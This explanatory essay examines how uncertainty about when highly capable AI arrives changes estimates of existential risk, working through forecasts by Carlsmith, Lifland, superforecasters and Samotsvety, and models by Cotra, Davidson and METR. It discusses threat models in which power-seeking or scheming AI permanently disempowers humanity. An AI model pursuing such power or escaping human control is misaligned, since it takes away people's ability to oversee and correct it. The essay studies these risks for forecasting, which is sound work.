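# How Uncertainty about AI Timelines Affects Estimates of Existential Risk

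## What is being forecast

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI leads to human extinction or to some other permanent loss of most of humanity's future potential. Researchers, forecasters and heads of AI companies have estimated its probability, and their estimates range from well under 1% to above 50%. Almost all of these estimates concern AI that nobody has built yet, so they include a forecast, even if unstated, of whether anyone will build AI far more capable than today's systems and, if so, when.

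The question of whether highly capable AI will arrive is easily confused with the question of when. Two hypothetical forecasters illustrate the difference. Anna is sure that highly capable AI will be built, and gives it a 50% chance of arriving by 2040. Boris gives it a 50% chance of ever being built. If it is built, he thinks it is equally likely to arrive before or after 2040.

| | By 2040 | After 2040 | Never |
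|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Boris | 25% | 25% | 50% |

Anna and Boris both give 2040 as the median arrival date for the AI, assuming it arrives at all. But Anna is certain that it will eventually arrive, so she gives it a 50% chance of arriving by 2040. Boris gives it only a 50% chance of ever arriving, and therefore a 25% chance of arriving by 2040. If they agree that such AI, once built, would carry a 10% chance of catastrophe, Anna's estimate of the overall risk is 10% and Boris's is 5%.

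The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) separates whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive from when it will arrive. The institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and skilled forecasters. The panel's median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and a median date of 2050 if that happens. Someone who held both views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 40% (half of 80%), not 50%.

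### Timelines as distributions

A forecaster's "timeline" is a probability distribution over the dates when a given kind of AI might arrive, including some probability that it never does. In *broad timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) works through Daniel Kokotajlo's distribution for AI that is "at least as good as top human experts ...". Kokotajlo co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress, and is well known for expecting powerful AI early.

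Kokotajlo's mode, the single most likely year in his distribution, is 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance that the AI will have arrived by then. His median, the date by which the chance reaches 50%, is 2030. His 80% interval, from the 10th percentile to the 90th, runs from 2027 to some point after 2050, which leaves a 20% chance that the true date falls outside it.

The mode comes before the median because the distribution is skewed to the right. AI cannot arrive in the past, so the curve starts abruptly on the left, but it can trail off for decades or centuries on the right. Ord finds the same shape, stretched differently, in the distributions of two other AI forecasters, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil.

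Any probability on "never" lies beyond the end of that tail, and a reader who sees only "after 2050" cannot tell whether the forecaster means 2060, 2300 or never. This is also a good reason to quote medians rather than averages, because any probability on "never" makes the average date infinite, while the median is finite as long as "never" has a probability below half. Boris has a median date only if he assumes that the AI arrives.

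When Ord sorts Kokotajlo's distribution by US presidential term, 28% falls in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that, and 24% in all later terms combined. A single number leaves out this spread, so somebody who hears "four years" will probably picture something between three and five.

### The thresholds

Forecasters also give dates for different kinds of AI. In AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, AI researchers gave dates for "high-level machine intelligence", while LEAP's experts gave theirs for a strict version of AGI. Users of the public forecasting website Metaculus forecast "weakly general AI", whose criteria fergusq lists in a comment on Greg Colbourn's *AI Risk timelines* (2026). The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, models the arrival of an "Automated Coder". Joseph Carlsmith, in one of the best-known attempts to quantify AI risk,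 considered advanced AI systems that can plan and are strategically aware. Ord prefers "transformative AI".

| Threshold | Key conditions |
|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | One unified system passes a version of the Turing test, matches people on a test of working out what pronouns refer to, reaches the 75th percentile on the mathematics part of the SAT, and learns the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* in under 100 hours of play |
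| Automated Coder | AI can do all the coding at a company that is building AGI, in place of its whole programming staff |
| AGI as LEAP defines it | A commercially available system outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour |
| High-level machine intelligence | "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers" |
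| Advanced, planning, strategically aware systems | AI is highly capable, makes and carries out plans towards objectives, and understands what power over people and resources would let it do |
| Transformative AI | AI could take over from humanity if it were misaligned (pursuing goals its makers did not intend), or has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or has doubled the global rate of technological progress |

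Four of these definitions can be roughly ordered by difficulty. From easiest to hardest, they are weakly general AI, the Automated Coder, LEAP's AGI and high-level machine intelligence. The last covers plumbing and surgery as well as desk work, and requires that the machines cost no more than people. The order is not strict, because LEAP's AGI has to be on sale, whereas AI Impacts told its respondents to "Think feasibility, not adoption". A machine kept in a laboratory could therefore count as high-level machine intelligence but not as LEAP's AGI.

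Carlsmith's threshold does not fit on that scale, because it concerns what kind of thing the AI is as well as how good it is. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) summarises his worry as being about capable agents whose objectives could conflict with human interests and whose strategies could favour getting more control. A system that outperformed every professional but only answered the questions put to it might count as AGI for LEAP and still not be what Carlsmith had in mind. A scheming system might well be what he had in mind even if it could not do manual work such as fixing a tap.

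Ord's threshold is the most loosely worded. He joins his three tests with "or" when he introduces the term, but his own forecast is for AI that could take over the world *and* is doubling the rate of progress, which is harder to meet. A commenter objected that people would argue for years about whether such tests had been passed. Ord replied that he knew of no crisp definition that would capture the date by which somebody must have solved alignment (getting AI to pursue the goals its makers intend) or paused development. With a verifiable test, such as replacing 99% of remote jobs, the forecaster gets stuck on the last 1%, perhaps jobs that the law reserves for people, and still needs a second forecast to connect the test with the danger. Ord's looser threshold seems right for planning, but nobody will be able to score his forecast cleanly.

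Metaculus made the opposite trade-off, and the comments on Colbourn's essay debate what was lost. Colbourn reads the forecast as a deadline for preventing catastrophe. fergusq replies that, apart from the Turing test, the criteria are narrow and harmless tasks, and that a company could fine-tune an existing language model to pass them without making it good at anything else. Colbourn points to the word "unified", which Metaculus included to rule out a bundle of specialised programs, and says that such a system would be general enough to automate AI research and so improve itself. fergusq has the stronger argument, because a single network trained on four tasks is unified, and none of the four tests measures the ability to do AI research. Colbourn's claim that the system could automate AI research might be true, but it needs a separate argument and its own probability.

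The same label can also refer to different thresholds. In an older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, "high-level machine intelligence" meant a machine able to do most human professions as well as a typical person. AI Impacts' survey used the term for a machine that beats people at everything, which is far harder. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) from the policy research organisation RAND, at one point attaches the older definition to a result from AI Impacts' survey. The Forecasting Research Institute makes a similar but smaller slip in a footnote to its post, where it describes AGI as beating *top* human performance instead of the 90th percentile.

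The wording of a question can shift forecast dates by decades. In the survey behind AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, taken in late 2024, the middle date for high-level machine intelligence was 2042. The middle date for the automation of every occupation was 2098, as the Hungarian news site Portfolio reports in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The two descriptions sound nearly alike, and the researchers who ran the survey say it is unclear why the dates are 56 years apart.

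Forecasts differ partly because people are dating different stages of AI development. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists (probably inside the company that built it), when it is deployed in widely used products, and when it measurably changes the economy or national security. In American manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after the first use of electricity. AI may spread much faster, because companies can distribute software almost instantly. Still, someone who predicts AGI by 2030 and someone who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

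A risk estimate therefore has to use the same definition of AI for the arrival date and the danger. Suppose someone gives Metaculus's weakly general AI a 90% chance of arriving by 2040, gives Carlsmith's kind of system a 30% chance by then, and thinks Carlsmith's kind would carry a 10% chance of catastrophe. Multiplying 30% by 10% gives a risk of 3%. If she uses the 90% instead, she gets 9%, and the extra six points come entirely from mixing the two definitions. An estimate can also be too low if it counts only harm that occurs after AGI arrives, because it will miss any harm from less capable systems. Sarma and colleagues point out that dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, biology or persuasion may come before AGI under any definition.

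### Where AI stands in late 2026

Current AI systems already do much of the work of building their successors. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, collects the companies' own figures, which each company counts in its own way. Anthropic's model Claude writes more than 90% of the code that goes into the company's codebase, and about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering there at any one time in August. By Anthropic's own rating, Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. OpenAI's research organisation uses 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every human workday. People still set the broad research directions and make the consequential decisions, such as whether to release a model. The testing organisation METR, which is independent of the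 companies, measures something narrower. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that in May METR put a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a human expert about three hours. Of the six thresholds, the Automated Coder looks closest to this work, though an AI that writes most of the code has not replaced the people who decide what the code should do. Ord mentions a *Nature* article arguing that current AI already counts as AGI. He would set the bar a bit higher, but he grants that the matter is debatable. Because today's AI already programs well, AI "far more capable than today's AI" would have to do a good deal more than that.

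### What counts as a catastrophe, and by when

Forecasters need to define the bad outcome as carefully as they define the AI system. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish three such outcomes. Extinction means that no living human remains. Irreversible collapse means that people may survive but have permanently lost the capacity to preserve or rebuild a viable civilisation. Permanent disempowerment means that humanity has lost meaningful influence over its long-term course and any realistic way of regaining it. This could happen even if people stay alive and prosperous. "Existential catastrophe" covers all three outcomes, so a person's probability estimate for it cannot be lower than their estimate for extinction.

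The organisers of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 contest in which subject experts and people with outstanding forecasting records debated existential risks, also used a death toll of more than 10% of humanity within five years. At today's population that is over 800 million people. This outcome only partly overlaps with existential catastrophe. A disaster that killed a billion people would meet the threshold, but it would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors rebuilt. A slow loss of control that killed no one could be an existential catastrophe without meeting the threshold.

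Surveys often combine several outcomes in one question. AI Impacts asked researchers for the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", as quoted in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The median answer in the late 2024 survey was 10%, and Portfolio rightly warns against reading this as a 10% chance of extinction. One respondent who answered 10% may have meant a 9% chance of disempowerment and a 1% chance of extinction, and another the reverse.

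News reports make comparisons harder still. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* cites Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% chance that AI could kill everyone, potentially within a decade. A few lines later, it cites a report by the MIT AI Risk Initiative that gives a 10% chance of more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses within five years if nobody adds safeguards. A million deaths is less than a hundredth of the tournament's threshold, and the financial threshold could be met without any deaths.

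The last element is the horizon, the date by which a catastrophe must happen to count. AI Impacts' question has no horizon. The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet included one when it polled 50 Nordic researchers and experts. Its definition required advanced AI to cause extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of human control over the future, before 2050, as Omni reports in *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*. A researcher who expects highly capable AI in the 2060s and thinks it will probably be fatal should give AI Impacts a high number and Svenska Dagbladet a number near zero. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers University in Gothenburg gave the newspaper estimates of 60 to 80%. AI cannot cause a catastrophe before it exists, so anyone who answers 80% must also think there is at least an 80% chance that sufficiently advanced AI arrives before 2050.

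## How the arrival date enters a risk estimate

A forecaster can turn a timeline into a risk estimate by splitting the future into periods. For each period she multiplies the probability that highly capable AI arrives then by the probability that it leads to existential catastrophe if it does. The second probability is the conditional risk. The overall risk is the sum of the products:

risk = p₁r₁ + p₂r₂ + … + pₙrₙ

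Here p₁ is the probability of arrival in the first period, r₁ is the conditional risk for an arrival in that period, and so on up to the last period, n. The p's add up to 100% minus the probability she gives to "never", which contributes no risk. If the periods are short enough, the r's form her risk curve, r(t), which gives the conditional risk for each arrival date t.

In the previous section, Anna and Boris had flat risk curves, at 10% for any arrival date. Suppose they now think the conditional risk is 20% for an arrival by 2040 and 5% for a later one. Anna assigns 50% to each period, so her estimate is 50% × 20% + 50% × 5% = 12.5%. Boris assigns 25% to each period and 50% to "never", so his estimate is 6.25%. If news then made Anna certain that the AI would arrive by 2040, her estimate would rise to 20%.

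With her old flat curve, the same news would have left her estimate at 10%. When every r is equal, the sum is r times the probability that the AI ever arrives, so the arrival date doesn't affect it. Someone who thinks AI would be equally dangerous in any decade has no reason to raise their overall estimate when timelines shorten, unless they also become more confident that it will arrive at all.

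When a risk estimate counts only catastrophes before a certain year, it depends on when AI arrives. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance of arrival before 2050, 30% between 2050 and 2070, 20% after 2070 and 20% never, with a conditional risk of 10% whenever it arrives. With no horizon, her risk estimate is 8%. If she counts only catastrophes before 2070, she excludes those from later arrivals, and her estimate falls to 6%. It may fall further, because a catastrophe can happen years or decades after AI arrives. If half of the catastrophes caused by AI that arrives between 2050 and 2070 would happen only after 2070, that period contributes 1.5% instead of 3%, and her total is 4.5%.

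When an estimate has a horizon, each r must be the probability of catastrophe by the horizon, given arrival at that date. This probability falls towards zero for arrivals close to the horizon, however dangerous the AI is. Earlier dates raise this kind of estimate even for somebody with a flat curve, because AI is more likely to arrive before the horizon and there are more years left in which a catastrophe could happen.

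### Lifland's table

The forecaster Eli Lifland, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, worked through a sum like this in *Forecasting thread* (elifland, 2022). He gave a rough probability and a conditional risk for each of five periods in which AGI might arrive. The last column here is the product of the two.

| AGI arrives | Probability | Conditional risk | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 1% | 65% | 0.65% |
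| 2025 to 2030 | 8% | 60% | 4.80% |
| 2030 to 2040 | 28% | 55% | 15.40% |
| 2040 to 2060 | 25% | 50% | 12.50% |
| After 2060 | 38% | 45% | 17.10% |
| Total | 100% | | 50.45% |

These are one person's exploratory numbers from September 2022, and the first period is already over. They are useful here only because they show the whole method. Lifland started with an overall risk of about 50%, thought about how much extra time would help (mostly by allowing more technical work on alignment), and then filled in the rows. The sum of 50.45% therefore shows that his numbers were consistent with each other, but it is not independent evidence for the 50%.

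The riskiest row contributes almost nothing to his total because he gave it a probability of only 1%, while the least risky row contributes the most. More than a third of the total comes from AGI arriving after 2060.

His probabilities add up to 100%, which leaves no row for "never". Either he was certain that AGI would arrive eventually, or the 38% in the last row included some chance that it never would. If 10 of those 38 points belonged to "never", his total risk estimate would drop by 4.5 points, to about 46%. He also didn't define AGI with the table, and one reader asked for a definition.

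A disagreement about when AGI will arrive can have a small effect on Lifland's estimate of overall risk but a large effect on the risk by 2040. Someone who accepts his conditional risks but is sure that AGI will arrive between 2025 and 2030 would put the overall risk at 60%, about a fifth higher than he does. No timeline could take her estimate above 65%, or below 45% if she is sure that AGI will come. For the risk by 2040, his first three rows add up to 20.85%, which is an upper limit because some of those catastrophes might happen after 2040. Her upper limit is still 60%, nearly three times his.

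In a separate forecast, Lifland put the risk of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2070 at 35 to 40%. That fits the table quite well, since the rows up to 2060 add up to 33% and arrivals in the 2060s would add a bit more.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, used a single arrival period, up to 2070, and focused on breaking down the conditional risk. He asked about catastrophes caused by AI systems that seek power over people in ways nobody intended. His argument has six premises, all with a deadline of 2070, and he gave each a probability assuming the earlier ones are true. The table also includes the median answers from a May 2023 survey of superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions.

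| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build advanced, planning, strategically aware AI | 65% | 80% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% |
| 3. It is much harder to build such AI so that it would not seek power in unintended ways than to build AI that would, but that still looks attractive to deploy | 40% | 58% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
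| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six multiplied | 5.1% | 0.2% |
| Overall risk as stated | about 5% | 1% |

Only the first premise is about arrival. Its probability, 65%, is p in the sum, and the probabilities of the other five premises multiply to r, 7.9%. The risk by 2070 is then 65% × 7.9%, or 5.1%. This estimate excludes arrivals after 2070, and Carlsmith notes that a later deadline would give a higher number.

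The 7.9% is also the highest estimate that changing the first premise alone can produce. Someone who has watched AI progress since 2021 may now be certain that such systems will be possible by 2070. If she raises the first premise to 100% and leaves the others alone, her risk estimate goes from 5.1% to 7.9%. Lowering the premise can change the estimate by more. Someone who gave it only 10% would end up at 0.8%. Raising either the third or the fifth premise to 100% would take the total to 12.8%, because those premises start lower than the first.

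In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%. He did not say which premises had changed, but the ceiling shows that shorter timelines alone could not have raised it that far. He must have raised at least one other premise, or the percentage point or two he allowed for scenarios outside the six premises. He had told one critic that he was considering raising the fifth premise, because worlds where AI does a trillion dollars of damage might be more likely than he had assumed to end in complete disempowerment. If he changed only that premise, he would have had to raise it from 40% to about 78% to reach 10%.

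The ceiling assumes that the probabilities of the other premises stay the same whatever the arrival date, and there seems to be little reason why they would. When Carlsmith gave the third premise 40%, one of his reasons for not going higher was that "50 years is a long time to make progress". Somebody who expects these systems in 2030 cannot use that reason. Arrival in 2030 also leaves 40 years for the fourth and fifth premises to come true before the deadline, whereas arrival in 2065 leaves five. Two people who both give the first premise 65% should therefore give quite different probabilities to the rest if one expects the systems around 2030 and the other around 2065. Carlsmith's estimates average over these differences because they cover a single period.

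He did not claim much precision either. When he used low and high values for all the premises, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. That range is much wider than the gap between 5.1% and 7.9%.

### Two groups of forecasters

The superforecasters' answers came from a project at Good Judgment, a forecasting company. Open Philanthropy, the foundation where Carlsmith worked, recommended a $231,000 contract for the project. Twenty-one superforecasters, ten of whom Good Judgment classed as AI experts, first answered alone in September 2022. They then debated the questions with other superforecasters on a shared platform and gave final answers in May 2023.

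The superforecasters found the first three premises more likely than Carlsmith did, with medians that multiply to 42% against his 21%. They gave a higher chance that the systems would be possible by 2070, and thought that companies would want to build them and that alignment would probably be hard. But they gave the last three premises 25%, 5% and 40%, which multiply to 0.5%, while Carlsmith's multiply to 25%. They seem to have expected people to catch the problem before it got out of control. Earlier dates would change their overall estimate little, since raising the probability that the systems are possible by 2070 from 80% to 100% would multiply it by only 1.25.

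Their low figure for the sixth premise seems odd at first, because it assumes that humanity has already lost power permanently. Carlsmith thinks that whether this loss would be an existential catastrophe is more a question of ethics than of forecasting, and he gave this as one reason for not moving his own estimates far towards theirs.

At the bottom of their column, the medians multiply to 0.2%, but the median overall risk is 1%. This is partly because the product of the medians need not equal the median of each person's product. Suppose three people rate two premises. The first gives them 100% and 20%, the second gives 20% and 100%, and the third gives 20% and 20%. The median for each premise is 20%, and these multiply to 4%. But the three people's own totals are 20%, 20% and 4%, with a median of 20%. The difference can also go the other way, as it did in the first round, in September 2022,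 when the premise medians multiplied to 0.9% but the median overall risk was 0.3%.

The other explanation for the gap is that some people did not multiply their answers. They estimated the overall risk separately, and although most first-round totals are close to the product of that person's own premises, a few are far from it. One superforecaster's six answers multiply to 0.007%, but that person put the overall risk at 5%, about 700 times higher. Another's multiply to 0.4%, but that person put the risk at 15%. The individual answers behind the 2023 medians are not public, so nobody outside the project can say how much each explanation contributed to the final gap.

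In answer to simpler questions about AGI, the superforecasters gave median probabilities of 12% that it exists by 2043, 40% by 2070 and 60% by 2100. If it exists by 2070, they gave a 6% chance that losing control of it leads to extinction or drastically curtails humanity's future by 2200. Multiplying 40% by 6% gives 2.4%, more than twice their 1% estimate for 2070, but the two may be consistent because the later deadline allows 130 more years. The 40% for AGI by 2070 is harder to reconcile with the 80% for Carlsmith's kind of system by the same date. The answers are compatible because the two thresholds differ, but Carlsmith doubted whether the difference in definitions justified such a large gap.

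A second group, the forecasting team Samotsvety, gave much higher numbers. Lifland started the team with Misha Yagudin and Nuño Sempere, and eleven of its members answered questions about both dates and risk in 2022. For each question, they dropped the highest and lowest answers and took the geometric mean of the remaining odds. They gave AGI a 32% chance of arriving within 20 years and a 73% chance by 2100. They put the risk of existential catastrophe from AI at 38% if AGI arrives by 2070.

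Combining these requires the probability of AGI by 2070, which Samotsvety did not forecast. It is presumably between 32% and 73%, which puts the risk from AGI that arrives by 2070 between 12% and 28%. Samotsvety's direct estimate of a similar risk, a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, was 25%. That falls inside the range, but the range is so wide that this is a weak check. A risk estimate and a timeline can be combined properly only if they cover the same periods.

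Individual members' estimates ranged from 10% to 70% for AGI within 20 years, and from 4% to 98% for the conditional risk. Lifland also reported separate figures for the five members who had not been heavily involved in effective altruism (a movement in which worry about AI is common) before joining. Their timelines were close to the whole group's, with a 26% chance of AGI within 20 years and 77% by 2100, but their conditional risk was 23%, well below the group's 38%. Five people are too few to prove anything, but their timelines explain little of the difference between their risk estimates and the group's.

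### The multiple-stage objection

Carlsmith's method has a well-known weakness, which Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, calls the multiple-stage fallacy. His example is the statistician Nate Silver, who split Donald Trump's path to the 2016 Republican nomination into six stages and got far too low a probability. Jeff Kaufman (2016) quotes Yudkowsky's account in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* and then defends the method.

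Yudkowsky describes three mistakes people make when they estimate the probability of an outcome by multiplying the probabilities of its stages. They fail to make the later probabilities conditional on the earlier stages, or they try to but adjust them too little. They forget that other routes may lead to the same outcome. They also avoid probabilities near 0 or 100%, so each extra stage lowers the total, and sceptics can make it as low as they like by adding stages.

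The first mistake can have a very large effect. Suppose the world is either careless or careful with new technology, each with a probability of 50%. In a careless world, each of six safeguards has a 90% chance of failing. In a careful world, each has a 10% chance. Averaged over the two worlds, each safeguard has a 50% chance of failing, and multiplying the six chances together gives 1.6%. But the real chance that all six fail is about 27%, almost all of it from the careless world. Once the first safeguard fails, the world is probably careless, so the second has an 82% chance of failing. If that fails too, the third has an 89% chance, and so on.

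In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares suspects that Carlsmith's 5% is mostly a product of this fallacy. Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. He points out that if people give every stage about 50% to sound reasonable, six stages will produce about 1.5% and three will produce 12.5%, whatever the subject. Carlsmith's 5% falls between the two. Soares's own figures for a three-premise version are 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. When he tried the six-premise version he got 69%, and he took the drop as a sign that the extra stages were lowering his estimate too.

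Carlsmith had anticipated some of this, and the three-premise version was his. He gave those premises 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to 4.6%, close to the 5.1% he got from six premises. If he had been writing down middling numbers out of habit, the shorter version should have come out much higher. This is a weak test, though, because he already had his answer, was trying to keep the two versions consistent, and says he had got used to thinking in six premises.

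Carlsmith's main reply to Soares is that some claims do need many things to go right, or wrong. For example, multiplying probabilities is the right way to assess a prediction that you will win the lottery and then get struck by lightning while a shark is eating you. Whether to multiply depends on whether the stages are separate in reality, and Carlsmith thinks at least three are: AI arrives, alignment is a real problem, and people fail to solve it. He sees no obvious reason why the difficulty of alignment should depend on how early AI arrives or how sensibly governments respond. But he accepts that the premises could be linked in a different way, because if Yudkowsky were right about one of them, that would be some evidence that he is right about the others.

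Kaufman defends the method on more practical grounds. Companies routinely estimate how many visitors will become customers by multiplying the rates for each step, and he says this works much better than guessing the total. Breaking a forecast into steps also forces people to think about each one. He agrees that it is hard to properly imagine several surprising things having already happened, and that this is a reason to trust the results less.

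A direct guess has problems too. TFD, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the reverse of the fallacy, in which someone argues that there are many separate routes to an outcome, slightly overestimates the probability of each, and so gets a total that is too high. People who argue this way seldom write the probabilities down, so the mistake is harder to spot than one in Carlsmith's table.

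A risk estimate also depends on whether the argument is broken into requirements for catastrophe or ways to avoid it. Carlsmith restated his argument as a list of ways for things to go well, any one of which would be enough, and got a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe. Soares was not reassured, because middling probabilities on such a list will always add up to a high chance of survival, just as middling probabilities on a list of requirements multiply to a low one. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, an earlier posting of Carlsmith's work, thought that being 95% sure of no such disaster by 2070 was "an awful lot of confidence". In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Lifland says he would rather ask how humanity could reach a state where catastrophe is extremely unlikely. A world still in danger in 2070 would not have reached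 that state, even though it had avoided catastrophe by Carlsmith's deadline.

Soares illustrated his point with an argument in which survival requires three conditions: humanity has at least 20 years to prepare (50%), alignment turns out to be fairly easy (75%), and researchers take the problem seriously and competently (60%). Multiplying these probabilities gives a 22.5% chance of survival, though the numbers are not his real estimates. Carlsmith rightly objects that survival does not strictly require all three conditions, since people might manage with less than 20 years or solve a harder problem.

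The arrival date plays a different role in Soares's illustration than in Carlsmith's argument, where early arrival only makes a dangerous system before 2070 more likely. In the illustration, catastrophe is certain if arrival comes within 20 years, and the risk drops to 55% if it comes later. Soares's real views also depend heavily on the date. His three premises leave a 23% chance of survival, and 15 of those 23 points come from the possibility that the systems are not feasible by 2070. When Carlsmith asked how Soares's numbers would change if AGI came after 2070, Soares said he would give humanity much better odds.

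## Dating the arrival with models

The sums in the previous section require a probability of arrival for each period. Lifland and Carlsmith chose theirs by judgement, but some forecasters calculate them with a model that turns quantities people can measure, or at least debate one at a time, into a distribution over arrival dates.

### Compute anchors

Cotra (2020) built the most influential early model of this kind in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. She defined transformative AI (TAI) as AI that changes the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did, and asked when a developer could afford the computation needed to train it. Computation is measured here in single arithmetic operations. Google used about 2.5 × 10²⁴ of them to train PaLM, a large language model from 2022.

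Nobody knows how much computation transformative AI would need, so Cotra used the human brain as a guide. One way to estimate the computation that goes into making a brain is to count what a person uses to learn over one lifetime, and another is to count the hundreds of millions of years of evolution that produced a brain able to learn. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, lists her six estimates and the weight she gave each.

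| Anchor | Computation needed, using 2020 methods | Median (operations) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What one brain performs from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short feedback | Enough to train a network with the brain's processing power, if feedback takes up to about 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | Enough to train a system with the brain's processing power and as many adjustable parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
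| Neural network, medium feedback | As for short feedback, but up to about 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long feedback | As for short feedback, but up to about 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | What all nervous systems have performed since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these is enough | More than any anchor implies | – | 10% |

The highest median is ten trillion times the lowest. Cotra thought the largest source of uncertainty was the "effective horizon length", which is how much data a system has to process before anyone can tell whether a small change has made it better or worse. It might be the length of a sentence for a true-or-false question about that sentence, but it could be far longer for a skill that takes people months to learn.

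Cotra then projected what developers could afford. She assumed that algorithms would double in efficiency every two to three years, that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years, and that spending on the largest training runs would double every two years after 2025. She capped spending at 1% of the largest country's GDP and assumed that prices would level off after falling about a millionfold.

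Before any cap applies, these trends multiply the affordable computation by about 2.5 each year, or by ten every two and a half years. If the true requirement is 1,000 times higher than expected, the AI arrives almost eight years later. Once spending hits its cap, the same error means a delay of more than 12 years, and the delay is longer still once prices stop falling. This partly explains why her distribution has such a long tail. It gave transformative AI about an 8% chance of arriving before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. She rounded the median to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

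The method fails if computation is not what holds AI back, or if the brain is a poor guide to what a machine needs. Cotra thought the model gave too high a probability of AI arriving by very early dates, because it left out obstacles such as regulation, and too low a probability of it arriving by late dates, because researchers would probably have found other routes by then.

In 2022 she moved her own median to about 2040. One of her main reasons was a lower target. She had previously pictured an AI that could do almost all the work of remote employees, especially scientists. She now thought that automating most AI research would be enough, because that would speed up AI progress so much that the rest would soon follow.

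Another finding from that year shows how the structure of a forecasting model can determine whether a result implies earlier or later AI. Researchers discovered that developers had been training large models on too little data, and that more data would give better results for the same amount of computation. Cotra counted this as a reason for later dates, although it seems to be a reason to expect AI sooner. Her framework set the size of the AI based on the size of the brain, so needing more data for a given size meant needing more computation.

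Sarma and colleagues report that AI progress has been faster than the 2020 forecast assumed, and that updating models of this kind with newer trends gives central estimates around 2030.

### AI that speeds up AI research

In a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson added the feedback that had led Cotra to lower her target. As AI becomes more capable, it takes over more of the work of AI researchers, which speeds up research and makes the next AI more capable. According to Sarma and colleagues, his main inputs are how readily AI can replace human researchers and how fast hardware gets cheaper and training gets more efficient. The output is a distribution over how long the transition takes.

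A simple example shows why the feedback matters. Suppose highly capable AI is 12 years of research away at the current pace. If AI doubles the pace after the first four years' worth of progress and doubles it again after the next four, the three stages take four years, two years and one year, so highly capable AI arrives in seven years instead of 12.

But AI may speed up only some of the work. Suppose half of the research time goes on experiments that have to wait for scarce computers, and AI cannot shorten the wait. Doubling the speed of the other half makes the whole process only 1.33 times as fast, and quadrupling it makes it 1.6 times as fast. The three stages now take four, three and two and a half years, for a total of nine and a half. The bottleneck therefore adds two and a half years, even though both versions use the same figures for how good AI is at research.

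Davidson found that, under a wide range of assumptions, AI could go from slightly speeding up research to fully replacing human researchers within a few years. Sarma and colleagues say that his results depend mostly on the rate and ceiling of automation, and that both are highly uncertain. His model is useful because it shows which assumption someone must reject if they expect a slow transition.

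### Extending a trend

A simpler method is to extrapolate a measure of AI progress. The most widely used measure is METR's time horizon. METR gives AI agents tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long human experts take to do them. An AI's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes in half of its attempts.

The horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) found that the doubling was speeding up, taking about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. By spring 2026, some forecasters were using a doubling time of about four months.

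To extrapolate, a forecaster divides the target length by the current horizon, takes the base-2 logarithm of that ratio to get the number of doublings needed, and multiplies by the doubling time. For example, if an AI had a 50% horizon of 16 hours at the start of May 2026, reaching a task that would take a person a working month (160 hours) would require a tenfold increase, or 3.3 doublings.

| Target | Doublings needed | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
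|---|---|---|---|
| 160 hours (one working month) | 3.3 | June 2027 | April 2028 |
| 1,600 hours (ten working months) | 6.6 | July 2028 | March 2030 |

Raising the target task length tenfold adds 13 months at the faster rate and 23 months at the slower one. So a forecaster can be badly wrong about which task length matters and still predict the date to within a year or two, if the trend continues.

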